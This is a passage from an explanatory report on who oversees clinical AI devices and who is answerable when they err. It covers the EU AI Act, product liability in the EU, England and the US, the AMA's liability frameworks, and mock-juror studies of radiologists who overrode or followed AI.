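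The main difference is that the US guidance is voluntary, while DCB0160 is legally mandatory in England and requires a named clinician, a hazard log and a written safety case. But the US guidance was written for AI and directly addresses local validation and changes in performance. A hospital in either country could reasonably use both, taking the safety officer and hazard log from DCB0160 and performance monitoring from the US guidance. Neither specifies what sensitivity to accept or how many cases to audit.

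### Whether hospitals keep watching

There is little good evidence on how many hospitals do any of this. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about medical AI, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live.

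That conclusion is too strong. A study of how well a model worked may not mention a safety committee that met every month, so some may have had oversight they didn't report. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how they chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight. Even if the 12 were a random sample and had described everything they did, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all deployments with such oversight would extend to about a quarter.

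The finding is still plausible, because research projects often have money for development and testing but none for the years that follow. Regulators could settle the question more directly by asking a random sample of hospitals for the latest audit of each device they use. They could ask when the audit was done, how many accepted outputs somebody reviewed, and what the hospital changed as a result.

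## Who is answerable when nobody catches the error?

Suppose the bleed-detection software misses a thin bleed on a Saturday night. A recent update made it worse at finding such bleeds, and the hospital did not test the new version. Only one radiologist is on call, so the scan waits four hours instead of one. The radiologist then overlooks the bleed too, and the patient goes home and suffers lasting brain damage. Her family will want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean four different things.

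Several people helped cause the error. The patient might have been treated in time if the manufacturer had tested the update better, if the hospital had checked it or had a second radiologist on call, or if the radiologist had seen the bleed. Helping to cause an error does not by itself make anyone blameworthy.

The duty to prevent an error differs by role. The manufacturer has to verify its updates, the hospital has to provide enough staff and check that the software works locally, and the radiologist has to read the scan with reasonable care. But a radiologist can't have a duty to notice a fall in sensitivity that shows only across hundreds of scans.

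Professional accountability means having to justify one's decisions to an employer or a regulator. In the UK, the General Medical Council can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise. Data scientists have no equivalent regulator, so this kind of accountability falls on clinicians even when they contributed least to the error.

Legal liability usually means having to pay compensation. To get it, the patient generally has to prove that negligence or a defective product injured her. The radiologist may not be liable, even for an error they helped cause and have to explain to the hospital, because a careful colleague might well have missed the same bleed.

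### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates duties to prevent errors but gives injured patients no right to compensation. It places most of these duties on the "provider", which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer, and some on the deployer. A deployer can be an individual as well as an organisation (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A doctor who runs a practice alone can therefore have the same duties as a hospital, but without the staff to share them.

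Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 14 lets the manufacturer build oversight measures into the device or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. This resembles ISO 14971's distinction between protective measures and information for users, but Article 14 doesn't rank the two as clearly. It also sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. An override button doesn't help if the device misses a bleed and nobody notices, and warnings about automation bias have had little effect in experiments.

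Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an article by the IT consultancy Cognizant, lists further duties: following the manufacturer's instructions, monitoring the system, keeping its automatic logs for at least six months, and immediately telling the manufacturer and the authorities about a serious incident. Patients may sue years after an injury, so a hospital that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum may be unable to show what the radiologist saw on the screen.

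Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this requirement, citing the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support the development of staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a sensible course, even if some staff learned little from it.

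### How the Act now applies to medical devices

This amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products such as medical devices, Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2027. The new date is 2 August 2028. IntuitionLabs, a software company, notes that this date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections.

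| | Who has the duty | Main duty | When it applies to medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Manufacturer and deployer | Support the AI literacy of staff | Already, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Manufacturer | Design the device for effective oversight | From 2 August 2028, if it is high-risk |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent, trained and supported overseers | From 2 August 2028, if the device is high-risk |

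Once Article 26 applies, the change to Article 4 will matter less for these devices, because the people who oversee them will need proper training anyway. Until then, the weaker duty is the only one of the three that applies.

Most AI medical devices will be high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the main exception is a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain devices in the lowest risk class. Industry associations wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules.

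The Omnibus nevertheless allows the European Commission to limit some duties where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so manufacturers could end up with fewer design duties under the Act while hospitals keep all of theirs.

A separate European Commission proposal would go much further. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in December, would move medical devices to another part of the Act's product list. Osborne Clarke explains that the Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent. Articles 14 and 26 are not among the provisions that apply directly to products in that part, so the duties planned for hospitals in 2028 could still change.

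### Who pays under European, English and US law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into national law, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

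A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might therefore win more easily by showing that the manufacturer had not designed the device for effective oversight.

The directive particularly helps patients when a clinician has missed the device's error. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the hospital. National law still governs negligence claims against the hospital or doctor.

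But a wrong output is not necessarily a defect. The software at the smaller hospital described earlier misses about 73 bleeds a year while performing as expected. A court might find a design defect if a safer design was practicable, or if the instructions overstated its accuracy. Otherwise, a patient whose bleed was missed may have no claim against the manufacturer, and none against a radiologist who took reasonable care.

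England has no special law on liability for AI. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. An NHS hospital is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and state-backed schemes normally pay the compensation. Software can't be negligent because it is not a legal person. A patient therefore has to show that a person or an organisation was at fault, or sue over a defective product. English product liability law dates from 1987, and it is uncertain whether it covers software supplied without a physical product.

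On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, which works to clarify how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special AI liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but a court may well find its reasoning useful.

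The final version covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation can't escape these duties by giving the work to somebody else. They could matter to a patient whose hospital sends its scans to an outside company, because the hospital may remain liable for the company's negligence. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* notes that the statement also considers whether somebody could be negligent for not using AI. A doctor could then face a claim for ignoring a device as well as for trusting it, though a claim for not using one would be hard to win while many responsible doctors still work without it.

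A case can be hard to prove even when the law is flexible. In CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomes the taskforce's work but says proving what caused AI harm and who should pay needs to be easier. The patient in the Saturday case would need the software version, its test results and the hospital's staffing records, whereas the radiologist's mistake is visible on the scan.

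In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. A patient who sues a doctor must prove that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. A claim against the manufacturer may be harder, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In most states, the maker of a prescription device can also meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A warning in the manual that the device can miss thin bleeds might therefore help the manufacturer defend itself, while weakening the defense of a radiologist who didn't read it.

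Federal law protects manufacturers from many state claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices went through the 510(k) process instead, which gives them much weaker protection. For physicians, a federal nondiscrimination rule creates new liability when their use of an algorithm results in discriminatory harm. The American Medical Association, the largest association of US physicians, objects to the rule in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*.

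### The liability sink

Critics of relying on clinicians argue that they become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors they had no realistic means of catching. The idea goes back to *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, which described how people blame the human operator nearest to an accident even when that person had little control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these accidents the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

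One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information. Automation had also left them few chances to practise flying by hand at high altitude. A radiologist who has relied on software for years could be in a similar position when the software misses a bleed.

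The argument is convincing when competent clinicians usually miss the same error. In Taib's study, experienced mammogram readers found a median of only 39% of the cancers that the software had missed. If a reader in a screening programme misses a cancer that the software has also missed, that is weak evidence that she was careless. But a court or an employer that knows where the cancer is can easily overestimate how visible it was at the time.

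A hospital could reduce this hindsight bias by mixing the scan and the device's output in with ordinary cases and showing them to other radiologists who don't know the outcome. If six out of ten also missed the bleed, it would be hard to justify blaming the first radiologist. Ten readers would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%), but this would still be better than asking one expert who already knows about the injury.

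Blame is also a poor way to get clinicians to catch more errors. In signal detection terms, fear of punishment can make a clinician more willing to override the device, but it can't make her better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Such fear may help if she had stopped looking at the scans altogether.

The word "liability" fits some health systems better than others. An NHS radiologist rarely pays compensation personally and is more likely to lose her reputation or face a professional investigation. A US physician may also face higher insurance premiums. The argument doesn't excuse someone who could have caught the error, such as a doctor who ignored obvious symptoms because the software gave a low score.

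### Why the treating clinician might have to stay responsible

Patients need someone to explain what happened and put it right. If the manufacturer blames the hospital's scanner, the hospital blames the update and the radiologist blames both, the patient may get no answer. The treating clinician knows the patient and makes the final decision. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* describes a panel discussion where a speaker named Curtis said that physicians who use AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". He also wanted the law to require developers to tell physicians what their tools can and can't do.

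Personal responsibility may also make clinicians more careful. A radiologist who knew that nobody would question her reports might start approving the software's output without checking it. And doctors already answer for decisions they base on other people's work, including laboratory results and trainees' opinions.

These comparisons support only part of the case. A doctor who acts on a plausible but wrong potassium result usually isn't to blame for the faulty laboratory machine, although she should question a result that doesn't fit the patient. A consultant can ask a trainee to explain an opinion and can learn over time how reliable the trainee is. A clinician often can't do the same with a device, especially after an update she wasn't told about.

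Even when several parties share responsibility, one person can answer to the patient if the hospital separates that role from taking the blame. The treating doctor can tell the patient what went wrong and arrange further care, while an investigator works out who should have prevented it. The patient can often claim all the compensation from one organisation, which then recovers a share from the others. If an English court awarded £1 million in the Saturday case and found the manufacturer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%, the patient could collect the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover £600,000 from the manufacturer. Many US states restrict claims for the full amount against one party, so a patient there may have to pursue each party for its share.

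The National Commission also favours shared responsibility, set out in contracts between manufacturers and hospitals. Such a contract does not bind patients, because they have not signed it. A powerful manufacturer could also use the contract to pass its costs to the hospital.

Sharing responsibility also leaves the patient uncompensated if nobody was negligent and the device was not defective. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. A similar scheme elsewhere could help patients harmed by a device's expected errors. Manufacturers and hospitals would have less financial reason to prevent errors, though, unless the scheme recovered money from those with poor records.

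### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The framework has no legal force. It is one of a series of AMA policies that together show more fully what the association wants from each party.

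NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on 9 November that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. An older AMA policy would also make developers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*.

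Health systems would be answerable for how they use AI. The older policy would assign all applicable liability to any person or organisation that requires the use of AI. For example, a hospital that required its radiologists to use the bleed-detection software would bear the liability arising from that requirement.

Bruce reports that the October framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. If the hospital in the Saturday case had made an enforceable promise to cover the manufacturer's losses, it would have to bear the whole £1 million, even though the court found the manufacturer mostly responsible.

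Physicians would remain responsible for their own part in the care. Under the November policy, the AMA will press for laws that protect them from claims over rejecting an AI tool's advice or working without it, according to NewsBreak.

Two weeks before the liability framework, the AMA proposed a general test for accountability in guidance on agentic AI, which performs clinical functions with some independence. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The table applies this test to the Saturday case.

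| | Authority and control | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designed and released the update | Could have measured its effect on thin bleeds | Could have held the update back |
| Hospital | Installed the software and set the weekend rota | Knew that scans waited four hours at weekends | Could have tested the update or added staff |
| Radiologist | Decided what to report on one scan | Did not know about the update | Could have seen the bleed, though a careful colleague might have missed it |

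The test puts most of the accountability on the manufacturer and the hospital, which seems fair on these facts. If the hospital had warned radiologists about thin bleeds and given them enough time, the radiologist's share would be larger. The test is less helpful when a device that everyone tested properly makes one of its expected misses, because no party did anything wrong.

The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in reducing their liability. That doesn't make its reasoning wrong, but manufacturers and hospitals would probably assign liability differently. They might argue, for instance, that a doctor who rejects correct advice without a good reason should not have special protection.

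### Mock jurors and radiologists who disagreed with the AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a device can worsen a radiologist's legal position. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software.

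Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half of participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the brain bleed. When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9% judged against the radiologist. But having an AI agree with her gave the radiologist no more protection than using no AI at all, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

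Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates. In the case where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, the proportion siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if an AI that rarely misses one had missed it. Learning the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, also helped the radiologist. At the middle threshold in the first table of this reference, that rate is 69% (95 of 138 flags), and a juror who knows this can see why a radiologist might dismiss a flag.

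*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, described a case in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when she had read it only after the AI flagged it.

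The second reading didn't help the patient in this case, so the participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for effort. A hospital shouldn't treat lower perceived liability as evidence that double reading catches more errors.

These were short, invented cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and may learn much more about the patient, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. The percentages therefore can't predict how often radiologists will lose in court. The comparisons between groups are more useful, because the researchers assigned participants at random.

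### Pressure to follow or override the device

A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for disagreeing with the device has a reason to follow it against her own judgement. Suppose fracture software flags 1,000 X-rays that she believes are normal, and 20 of them do show a fracture. If she follows the software every time, 980 patients get a needless splint and another appointment. If she trusts her own judgement, she misses 20 fractures. If a missed fracture does 20 times as much harm as a needless splint, those 20 misses do as much harm as 400 needless splints, so patients as a group are better off when she trusts her own judgement.

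Her legal risk is different, because the 20 patients with missed fractures may sue her, while few people sue over a needless splint. If all 20 sued, and real jurors decided as the mock jurors did for the brain bleed, she would lose about 15 of the cases if the software had flagged the fractures, or ten if it had also missed them. She would have an incentive to order the splints, and her department's override rate would fall even though the software had not improved.

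Liability can also push clinicians to override correct advice. Software might recommend an unusual drug dose that suits a particular patient. If something goes wrong, a doctor who followed that advice has to defend departing from normal practice, while a doctor who gave the usual dose can point to colleagues who would have done the same, even if the software was right. The pressure is probably greatest when a device recommends something most doctors would not have considered, which is also when it might help most.

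The AMA's November policy would relieve the pressure to follow a device, but if the law protected doctors only when they rejected its advice, rejecting it would become the legally safer choice. In the earlier signal detection example, moving from a moderate to a high readiness to override increased errors with the more accurate device from 248 to 655 in 10,000 cases.

A fairer legal standard would treat accepting a device's output and rejecting it alike. In either case, the court would ask whether a competent clinician with the same time, information and knowledge of the device's error rates could reasonably have made the same decision. There would still be room for argument about what is reasonable. Under this standard, a short note of the clinician's reasons, written before she knew the outcome, would be valuable evidence whichever decision she made.
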